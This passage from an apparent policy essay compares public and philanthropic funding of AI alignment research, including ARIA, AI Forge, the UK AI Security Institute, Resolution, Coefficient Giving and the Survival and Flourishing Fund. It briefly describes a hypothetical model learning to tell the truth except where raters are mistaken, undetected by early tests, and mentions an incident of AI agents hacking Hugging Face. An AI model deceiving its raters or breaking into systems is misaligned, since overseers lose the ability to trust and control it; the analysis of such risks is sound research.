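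In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million went from this work to open-source tools for producing and checking proofs. Her second reason for changing the programme's direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer dangerous AI than a general chat service, but companies were already making such AI openly available.

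The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will try to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some of this work is still relevant to alignment, since one aim is to contain AI agents, and the tools should help people check AI's work. But much of the programme now aims to protect software from attackers, whether or not any AI is misaligned.

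Stopping the competition was probably right, even though applicants may have wasted weeks on their proposals. Public money adds little when companies are about to do the same thing anyway. It is less clear that the gatekeeper idea should have lost priority because governments weren't ready to agree on it. A funder planning further ahead might have kept a small team working on it in case governments changed their minds.

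### The American programmes

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals on AI safety in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Its partners were Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), two of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. Philanthropists therefore funded part of the programme, while a public agency ran the competition. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. According to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, they went to only 11 projects. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the programme.

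The NSF's next large effort, AI Forge, is a joint programme with DARPA. The two agencies developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. It covers interpretability, AI control, and robustness against attack. DARPA (2026) argues that industry neglects many national security problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. Economists make much the same point about appropriability, but DARPA applies it to the needs of military and intelligence agencies instead of those of the general public.

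Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies had helped define the research challenges. Universities had about three weeks to respond to the first request for information, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses.

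GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains the selection process. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle. A governing council invites the teams with the best proposals to a pitch day, then chooses the winners, who get 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, excluding computing, which teams request separately. Later cycles should follow about every six months. By August 2026 the first call had closed, but no projects were active.

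Some of the rules are good for alignment. Winners should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so anyone can use it, and they don't have to pay for frontier models and computing out of their research budgets. Other rules fit the field badly. Even a large university with six strong alignment groups can enter only one proposal, so the money may be spread more widely than the talent, as Senator Kilgore would have liked. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, although many of the best young people in American AI come from abroad. Others can take part with approval.

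AI Forge may also use alignment terms for somewhat different work. In alignment research, "control" means guarding against a model that may be misaligned. Marge's letter describes it as "ensuring reliable performance", which could include reducing the mistakes an honest model makes on a noisy battlefield. The first awards will show more clearly how much of the programme is alignment research.

### Why the institute's alignment team left

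In 2026 Irving left the British institute to found Resolution. Several colleagues went with him, including Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* profile. The fund therefore lost both its scientific leader and the person who ran it at about the same time. This probably helps explain why the second round didn't happen, although a lack of money could also have prevented it.

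Irving had moved into government only in 2024, after leading research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination was important and that too few technical people were working on it. The founders give different priorities in their statement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. They think that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that the labs' experiments are unlikely to show in advance that it will be safe. They want to pursue many theoretical approaches at once, with the researchers in close contact, arguing that separate groups that share ideas only every six months may have time for very few exchanges.

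To carry out the plan, the founders wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if their AI-assisted research went well. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. A government could afford that much, but the British government had left a gap of less than £20 million in its own fund for outside donors to fill.

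The founders explain at length why they didn't join an AI lab, but they don't separately explain why they left government. Access to models is unlikely to be the reason, since the institute advertises priority access to the best ones. They avoided the labs partly to be free to speak out, and they may have left government for the same reason, because civil servants can't easily contradict ministers in public.

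Pay may also have mattered, though the founders don't mention it. Most offers for one of the institute's technical roles fall between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension. The organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, and the labs often pay far more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading labs. It seems to be able to recruit good people but to have trouble keeping enough of the ones its grant programme depended on.

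The institute's management has changed often too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the founding director moved to a more senior post in 2025 and a former head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ took over temporarily. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had just become the prime minister's AI adviser as well. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

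ARIA handled a similar change better. When Dalrymple stepped down as programme director, he was replaced by Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began. He stayed on as an adviser, and the changeover did not affect existing contracts for the proof tools. DARPA's managers also leave every few years, so an alignment programme can survive turnover if someone who knows it well is ready to take over.

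### Is government too slow?

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thinks AI safety is a natural job for philanthropy because "it's not something where government is going to move as fast". In an interview with Ben Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he added that state AI institutes have had "a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He sees philanthropy as paying for public goods until governments are ready to regulate. Berger has an obvious interest in this argument, but it can be checked against the dates.

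The foundation's grant to Resolution took six weeks from start to finish, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*. Public funders have taken anywhere from a few conversations to most of a year:

| Decision | Time |
| --- | --- |
| ARIA cancels a competition for specialised AI | A few conversations |
| Coefficient approves $160 million for Resolution | Six weeks |
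| The institute's Challenge Fund decides on an application | Up to about ten weeks, by its own timetable |
| ARIA chooses eight cybersecurity projects | At most five months after the deadline |
| The Alignment Project launches and announces its first grants | Just under seven months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Alignment Project, which had to advertise, read 800 applications and compare them, whereas Coefficient chose a single organisation with a famous founder. An open competition takes longer but can find people the funder has never heard of. Private competitions can be slow too. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has not yet announced its awards.

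Berger is broadly right that governments are usually slow, but ARIA's quick decision suggests that this is partly because of the rules they choose. A legislature that wants faster decisions can let an agency act on its staff's judgement, if it is willing to defend some mistakes.

The difference in scale is harder to dismiss. ARIA's £59 million over about three and a half years comes to about £17 million a year, and much of it is for software security. Coefficient committed almost ten times the Alignment Project's entire budget to AI safety in 2025 alone. These figures understate the British effort because they leave out the institute's own staff and testing. But the same government backed a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million in November 2025, which suggests that alignment funding was small because ministers had other priorities rather than because they lacked money.

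### What public money is supposed to add

Supporters of public funding argue that the developers of a technology that will affect everyone should answer to the public, that a state has no AI model to sell, and that it can wait longer for results than investors will. They also think a government that has to regulate AI needs people who understand it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said when he announced the Alignment Project that it was crucial to ensure that AI was "behaving in our interests".

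The record on accountability is fairly good. The institute published a full list of the projects it funded, while by November the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its grants for AI resilience. Voters can also replace the ministers responsible. But the notice about the missing second round gives no reason for it, and the public doesn't know how the cost of the first round was divided. This kind of accountability depends on politicians and journalists asking about these gaps.

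Public bodies are also less independent of the AI companies than the argument implies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute can't force a company to hand over a model. It relies on goodwill, which gives it a reason to be careful about embarrassing a lab. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Alignment Project. In the United States, DARPA invites companies to join AI Forge partly by offering them a chance to shape how people verify the next generation of AI. None of this shows that a company has influenced a grant, and a state body has far less to gain from a flattering result than the company that sells the model. But a legal right to test models would do more to make the British institute independent than a larger grant budget.

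Of the claims made for government funding, the claim that it is patient has the least support so far. The Canadian grants last a year unless CIFAR extends them, and AI Forge's projects last 12 months. The NSF's programme had two deadlines before it closed. ARIA planned a programme lasting several years but changed its aims twice, for good reasons. Government could be a patient funder, as the Office of Naval Research was after the Second World War, but so far its alignment grants have mostly suited quick applied projects.

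Changes of government haven't ended the work. The British institute has outlasted a change of prime minister and several ministers, and AI Forge treats interpretability and control as priorities under an administration that dislikes heavy regulation. Both countries kept the work going partly by calling it security. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped "Safety" from its name the same year. This brought in sponsors with larger budgets, but they want AI that works for soldiers and resists attackers. A theorist studying whether a model's good behaviour will last may find it harder to make the case for defence funding.

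The argument about expertise has more support. The institute's testers have found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, and its researchers knew enough to judge 800 proposals from fields as different as economics and physics. Berger thinks philanthropy can develop such experts for regulators to hire later. But in 2026, a foundation paid for some of the state's best alignment researchers to leave. They are still working on alignment, so the field may have gained from the move, but the government now has fewer people who can judge whether Resolution's results are right.

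## What does philanthropy add, and what does it distort?

Foundations can pay for work that voters have not asked for and companies cannot sell. Cari Tuna made this argument in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. She said foundations are freer to take risks because governments have to justify decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. This freedom also means that few people can stop a foundation that is making a mistake.

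### How the Rockefeller Foundation built a field

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put the mathematician Warren Weaver in charge of its natural sciences programme. Weaver thought biology was ready for the methods of physics and chemistry, but few university departments had a place for people who wanted to combine these fields. He looked for such people and supported them for years at a time. His grants encouraged the chemist Linus Pauling, who had been studying minerals, to work on haemoglobin and other biological molecules. Weaver also paid for instruments, such as centrifuges fast enough to separate proteins by weight. In 1938 he named the field molecular biology.

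The results took decades. In 1939 the Rockefeller Foundation began supporting Max Perutz, a young chemist at Cambridge who wanted to work out the structure of haemoglobin, and he succeeded about twenty years later. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 for work on the molecular basis of heredity had received money from the foundation at some point.

That record slightly overstates the foundation's contribution, because the foundation chose people who were already promising and often had other support. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that Weaver favoured techniques borrowed from physics over biologists with more original ideas. Still, Weaver was funding molecular biology two decades before the field had a journal of that name, which shows that a foundation willing to wait can assemble a field before anyone else recognises it.

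Coefficient Giving has tried to do the same for AI safety, partly by paying for training. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* points to MATS, a research training programme that admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Many might have entered the field anyway, since a programme that selective can choose people who are already committed.

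### A charity that paid a drug company

Around 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, began paying Aurora Biosciences, a small company, to look for drugs that would correct the faulty protein behind the disease. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001, and the foundation kept paying in return for a share of future sales. It spent about $150 million in all. The first drug, Kalydeco, reached American patients in 2012. It worked very well for the 4% or so of patients who had a particular mutation, and later Vertex drugs can help about 90%. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, 22 times what it had put in, and promised to spend the money on research and care.

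Vertex charged about $300,000 a year for Kalydeco. Doctors and patients objected, and some pointed out that donations had helped pay for the drug's development. The foundation had conflicting interests, because its patients needed a lower price while its royalties rose with Vertex's sales. Nobody has shown that the royalties influenced its decisions, and it could fairly say that Vertex might have dropped the project without the prospect of a large profit. But it might have had more influence over the price if it had negotiated a price limit at the start.

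A foundation could pay an AI company for alignment research in the same way. It should ask for published results in return rather than a share of the company's income, which would give the foundation a reason to want the product to sell.

### The malaria "cartel"

Arata Kochi ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme when the Gates Foundation was becoming the dominant private funder of malaria research. In a memo to the organisation's head, which *The New York Times* reported in February 2008, he complained that the foundation's money was narrowing scientific opinion. He described leading malaria scientists as a "cartel" whose linked funding gave each an interest in protecting the others' work, and he said independent reviewers were getting harder to find.

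The foundation replied that it encouraged outside review. Kochi may also have been wrong about one of his main examples, a preventive drug treatment for infants. He thought the foundation was promoting it too eagerly, but the WHO recommended it in 2010. Still, his complaint about reviewers doesn't depend on that treatment, or on anyone at the foundation applying pressure. Suppose a field has 30 experts and one foundation supports 24. If a journal picks three reviewers at random, there is about a 50% chance that the foundation supports all three.

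### How Coefficient Giving decides

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, describes, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), three ways its grants come about. Some begin with an application, and others renew or enlarge earlier grants. Increasingly, Coefficient's staff decide that an organisation should exist, look for someone to found it and help them start it. Muehlhauser's examples of what is missing include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

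This is close to how Weaver worked. The approach takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to make room for it. A researcher whose idea doesn't match a gap Coefficient has identified may therefore find it harder to get the idea considered. Coefficient has since opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders that offers from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow.

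Coefficient Giving has also become much faster at approving grants. It took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and six weeks to approve Resolution's $160 million. It now requires fewer approvals and conducts shorter investigations. It also urges the grantees it trusts to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries.

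Taking longer to decide is more valuable for larger grants. If several more months of checking cut the chance of wasting a grant from 30% to 25%, that would save an average of $500,000 on Tsimerman's grant, which may not justify the delay, but $8 million on Resolution's. A funder can also protect itself by holding back part of the money until it sees results, as Coefficient did with Resolution.

### Resolution

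Resolution combines Geoffrey Irving's former team at the British AI Security Institute with Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work there. He joined Resolution with Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The organisation launched under the name Sequent, with its main office in Berkeley.

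The grant gives Resolution $108 million as a base, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other alignment researchers and shared infrastructure. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities offer, though it won't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff.

Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that a model's good behaviour in training will continue in situations nobody can test. One such reason would be a proof that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then change how people train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

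Timaeus's contribution is singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes an ideal learner choosing between possible solutions. Roughly, the learner prefers whichever solution has the lowest value of

n × L + λ × ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error on them, and λ measures its complexity. A solution has a low λ if many different settings of the network's weights produce it.

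Suppose a model could learn to tell the truth, or could learn the more complicated rule of telling the truth except where its human raters are known to be mistaken. The second rule fits the raters' choices slightly better. With made-up numbers:

| Rule | L | λ | Total at 10,000 examples | Total at 100,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | 0.11 | 10 | 1,192 | 11,115 |
| Tell the truth except where raters are mistaken | 0.10 | 50 | 1,461 | 10,576 |

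The honest rule leads at first, but the other rule overtakes it at about 43,000 examples. Early tests of the model would show no sign of this change. Real training follows this ideal only loosely, and nobody can yet calculate such a crossing point for a frontier model. If researchers could, they would know when to intervene during training.

They would still need to know what behaviour to aim for, and Resolution hopes that debate and other methods of oversight can help with this. Learning theory might in turn fill a gap in debate. A proof may show that two debating systems are safe once each has found its best strategy, but this does not help if training never gets them there. Resolution also lists research on estimating very rare failures, on game theory and on the "personas" that models adopt. Each area will have a director with considerable freedom. The founders say that all these approaches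 could fail.

Resolution's founders stayed outside the frontier labs so that they could speak out freely and pursue a wider range of approaches. They feared that anyone who joined a lab to try something different would be drawn into urgent work on current models. Both reasons are good, but Resolution is starting out dependent on a single funder, Coefficient. The founders want to add others once they have something to show. They also admit that they may take experienced researchers from smaller groups, and they don't plan to hire beginners who would need a lot of mentoring.

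### One funder and few grantmakers

Depending on one funder is risky even when its judgement is good. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give, withdrew from several areas, including research on whether AI systems might be conscious and organisations associated with the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These decisions may have been sensible, but the groups affected had few other funders to apply to.

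Suppose three funders each wrongly reject three good projects in ten. If they judge independently, a good project has a 2.7% chance of being rejected by all three, compared with 30% if two of them copy the third. Coefficient has asked for more funders who think differently. It estimates that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, because they go to good projects that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund.

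New funders need people to choose their grants. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Manifund now counts 43 on Coefficient's AI teams alone, so either the field has grown or the two counts differ in whom they include. Muehlhauser expected each new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year. When Coefficient fails to hire one, he wrote, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

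Some readers of his post doubted this. One, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient needed more staff to find them. The reader argued that if the fund's part-time evaluators can pick good grants in a month or two, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that if they can't, the fund should stop making grants.

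Muehlhauser answered that some organisations wanted money from other sources, and that some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He said others had recently received a grant or were waiting in a queue, and his staff had no time to look at them again. Only the last two reasons concern staff time, so hiring more staff would not get every good project that needs money funded.

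Another reader estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations, which doesn't sound like a shortage of grantmakers. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the estimate left out people who would join the field if someone funded them. That reply is fair if Coefficient mainly creates organisations, but much weaker if it mainly renews grants to groups it knows well.

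In September Coefficient said that staff time was its main constraint, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have recently finished a round of hiring. It may also be short of managers, since Muehlhauser says it can hire only so many junior people before it needs more experienced staff to supervise them.

### Spreading the judgement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoids a large permanent staff by recruiting evaluators for each round. Under the method described in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each evaluator provides a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable further money would be as the applicant's funding grows. Software turns these curves into grants, and the donors decide how much money each evaluator's curves will direct.

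For example, an evaluator might value the first dollar to a theory group at 10 and the first dollar to a testing group at 6, with each value falling by one for every $100,000 the group receives. The theory group gets the first $400,000, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6. After that, the two groups share equally. If the evaluator directs $1 million, the theory group gets $700,000 and the testing group gets $300,000, and another dollar would be worth 3 at either.

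When donors let several evaluators each direct some of their money, an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator who controls enough of it. This method suits unusual projects that a committee might reject, and donors don't have to rely entirely on one adviser.

The 2026 round strained the system. Evaluators faced about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF asked each of them for 30 hours of work. One evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) about buggy software, inexperienced colleagues and a five-month wait for decisions. One task allowed an hour to score 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. This evaluator read no application in full, and many evaluators relied on AI summaries. A colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until someone questioned the curves.

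The fund's operator, Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. That still leaves only 36 minutes for each, before any meetings. It also pointed to more than $8 million in faster "speculation grants" in April and May, which about 40 people can approve outside the main round. The critic still thought the fund's grants did over half as much good as a better system could with the same money.

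The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned $10–20 million for its main track and $2–4 million for a track devoted to freedom. The main track got $13.5 million, but the freedom track got $31 million. Applicants had no way to predict this result, which is a drawback of letting donors decide late.

There was also a dispute about who could block a grant. With many independent evaluators, the field is less likely to miss a good project, but somebody is more likely to fund a harmful one. If three funders each independently have a 5% chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 14%. SFF's operator can refuse to handle a grant because of this risk, and in 2026 it refused some that evaluators had recommended.

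The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took advice from nine outside organisations, five of them anonymous. According to its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages to evaluators wrongly suggested that this panel could veto grants. The fund's operator chose the members from organisations it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and particularly wanted the views of those active in the same area as a proposed grant. These organisations know the subject, but some may have been judging their competitors. In October SFF also withdrew a recommendation for an alignment researcher over public statements it found objectionable. A donor is entitled to do that, but other grantees will have noticed and may be more careful about what they say in public.

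Lightcone Commons uses a similar method but tries to fix some of these faults. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by someone who has evaluated four SFF rounds, explains that evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests and that applicants answer only four questions. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which would average up to $60,000 each if fifteen people shared a $45 million round. This fee pays for more careful work but also rewards evaluators for attracting donors.

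Not all of this judgement is new, since at least two of Lightcone's first fifteen evaluators, the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, also evaluated grants for SFF in 2024. BlueDot Impact reaches more unfamiliar people with very small grants. It has made about 1,300, averaging around $7,000, which is enough to try out an idea but not to start an organisation.

### Money from AI shares

Much of the next wave of giving depends on the price of AI companies' shares. In May Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, 5% of the resulting $37 billion would be enough to double what philanthropists now give to AI safety.

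Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at an initial price of $83. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out the giving that its shareholders and staff have promised:

| Source | Approximate value | Share price used | When the money can move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic owns | $74bn | $87.64 | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23bn | $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
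| Anthropic's matching shares | $53bn | $95 | After employees give |
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112bn | $83 | Up to a year after listing for most shares |

The founders' pledges are the least certain, because the company's own filing calls them "voluntary, revocable". Their value also changes quickly. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them using the last private share price in October, and less than a month later they were worth 40% more.

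None of this money is set aside for alignment. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that global health and animal welfare charities were also preparing for a share of it. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

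Donors who hold AI shares have a conflict of interest. If a grantee found that no known method could keep the next generation of models safe, and governments responded by halting the training of those models, Anthropic's shares would fall and so would the donors' budgets. Grantmakers know this without being told. Even if the founders keep their pledges in full, together they will still own about $28 billion of shares at the listing price.

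Older funders have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences, and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic also invested. It isn't clear how much of that stock most of them still hold. A field with several funders is less diversified than it looks if they all own shares in the same company.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether its spending depends on the shares. Coefficient has a clearer rule for its new investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures donate all the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, according to Manifund. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of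 dollars by the end of 2027.

The rule removes most of the financial interest. Coefficient would still regret a fall in the shares' value because it also wants the malaria charity to do well, but that is a much weaker motive than profit.

The OpenAI Foundation can't follow the same rule so easily, because owning OpenAI is much of its purpose. It holds about a quarter of the company and appoints its board. At OpenAI's spring valuation of about $850 billion, the stake would be worth around $220 billion. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, and outside researchers can't apply for money.

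The foundation therefore has more to lose from an embarrassing finding than any other funder in the field. It also has more power to act on one, because it controls OpenAI's board and could order the company to change how it trains or releases models. A list of its grants would help outsiders judge how it uses this position, for example by showing whether it pays anyone to look for faults in OpenAI's products.

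Its hiring has already affected other funders. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the foundation in July, and Schmidt's website still lists no successor. That may help explain why Schmidt is late announcing its awards.

### If the shares fall

A foundation that holds its money in shares can lose half of it in months, while its grantees are partway through plans that last for years. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of AI shares and spends 10% a year, or $1 billion. It has promised $700 million of that to existing grantees. If the shares fall by 60%, 10% is only $400 million. The foundation must then break promises or sell more shares at a low price, which leaves less for later years.

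AI safety has lost a funder suddenly before. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed about $160 million by September 2022. Two months later his exchange collapsed and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received the money they were promised, and others worried that they might have to return money they had already spent. The collapse involved fraud, so it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's shares are to fall, but a fall could affect a grantee with salaries to pay in much the same way.

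Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. How much this matters depends on why those companies' shares fall. If AI proves less capable than investors hoped, there is less money for safety but also less urgency. If AI improves quickly, the shares probably rise, and the money for safety grows with the danger. The bad case is a serious accident that frightens investors and customers, because the need for research would rise as the money for it disappeared.

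Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares as soon as the rules allow and paying grantees several years in advance. They would miss any later rise in the share price, but researchers lose more from a cancelled grant than they gain from a doubled one.

### The case against the network

Critics of this funding network disagree about what is wrong with it. Some people in the AI industry think it has spread exaggerated fears and let a few wealthy donors buy influence for an eccentric view. Coefficient's early staff had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in 2023 *Politico* reported that the foundation's money was helping to place AI advisers in congressional offices.

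Alexander Berger told Smith in an interview that supporting minority views with strong arguments is a proper job for philanthropy. He also thinks that recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, show that the early bets on AI safety were right. He is judging his own work, but the incidents did happen, and it is now hard to argue that nobody should have been preparing for them.

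Other critics think the network is too close to the labs, especially Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Many people whose training Coefficient funded work on safety teams at the labs and in government. These critics expect donors on Anthropic's staff to favour technical research, which lets companies keep developing AI, over campaigns to stop them.

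Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and some evidence supports him. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Resolution, whose founders want to be free to announce that alignment is failing. Tallinn, despite his investment in Anthropic, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Neither donor seems to be trying to buy praise for the labs.

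This is a weaker answer to Kochi's complaint, because donors who never interfere can still end up funding people who share the donors' assumptions, train one another and review one another's work. Resolution's founders believe something similar has happened inside the labs. Coefficient could find out whether it has happened among its own grantees by funding capable researchers who think its largest bets are mistaken, with enough money and time to make their case.

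## What happened when research moved between public and private hands?

The balance between public, charitable and company alignment research could change again within a few years, as it has in other fields. A company raced a public project to sequence the human genome. American chipmakers pooled part of their research, partly with government money, and aircraft makers relied for decades on a public laboratory's wind tunnels. AI research moved from universities to companies.

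### The human genome

In 1990 a public consortium, the Human Genome Project, set out to read the full sequence of human DNA by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories followed the Bermuda rules, named after where the heads of the largest laboratories had met, and posted each new stretch of sequence on an open website within 24 hours. A laboratory that held data back could expect this to count against its next grant application.

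In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, that planned to sequence the whole human genome in three years. The public project moved its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project carried on and finished in April 2003.

For up to two years, some genes were therefore available only from Celera. Anyone could look at them for free, and academics could use them in non-commercial research. But users could not pass the data on, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Everyone knew the same genes would soon be free, but Venter said his customers "didn't want to wait for it".

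Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Her simplest comparison covers genes that first became available in 2001:

| | Held by Celera | Always public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average papers per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

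If Celera's genes had matched the others in publications and diagnostic tests, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and about 40 more genes with a test. But the comparison is unfair to Celera, because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had already published on each gene, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33, or from about 1,400 lost papers to about 550.

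Her most convincing test uses only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict when it was resequenced. Research on each group increased in the year it became public. The later group soon caught up in new papers per year, but until at least 2008 scientists knew less about which traits its genes affected. This pattern is consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year under Celera's terms.

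Companies could have bought a licence, but Williams suggests that a company with an idea for a test would have had to describe it to Celera, which could then have developed the test itself. Academics didn't need a licence, but some were unsure what Celera's terms allowed. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

Celera probably also did some good, because the public project sped up after Celera entered the race. Williams doesn't estimate the value of getting the genome sooner, so her results don't show that the world would have been better off without the company. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead of Celera's, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams points out that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone's use of the data.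 A foundation could similarly buy an AI lab's monitoring software and release it.

Alignment research has less time than genetics to recover from a delay. Scientists who neglected a gene in 2001 could still study it in 2003, because the gene had not changed. If a lab waits two years to share a method for finding faults in AI models, the method may no longer work on current models.

### SEMATECH

In the early 1980s American chipmakers mostly did their own research on manufacturing and were losing customers to Japanese rivals. According to the National Academies' *Panel 1*, American companies got 80 to 90% of their silicon wafers through the production line, while Japanese companies got 98% through. The US Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips, and in 1987 it agreed to pay about half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 companies, including Intel and IBM,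 with a budget of roughly $200 million a year.

SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, worked out how to improve it and passed the results to its members, but sold no chips itself. Member companies lent it more than half of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in chip sales paid 5%, while one with $5 billion paid 0.3%. Many small companies said they couldn't afford to join.

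Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether membership led companies to do more research. They used 1970 to 1993 accounts from 71 companies, six of which had been members. After allowing for each company's usual spending and for changes across the industry, they estimated that membership reduced a company's total research spending, including its dues, by about 1.4% of sales, or about $300 million a year for all members combined.

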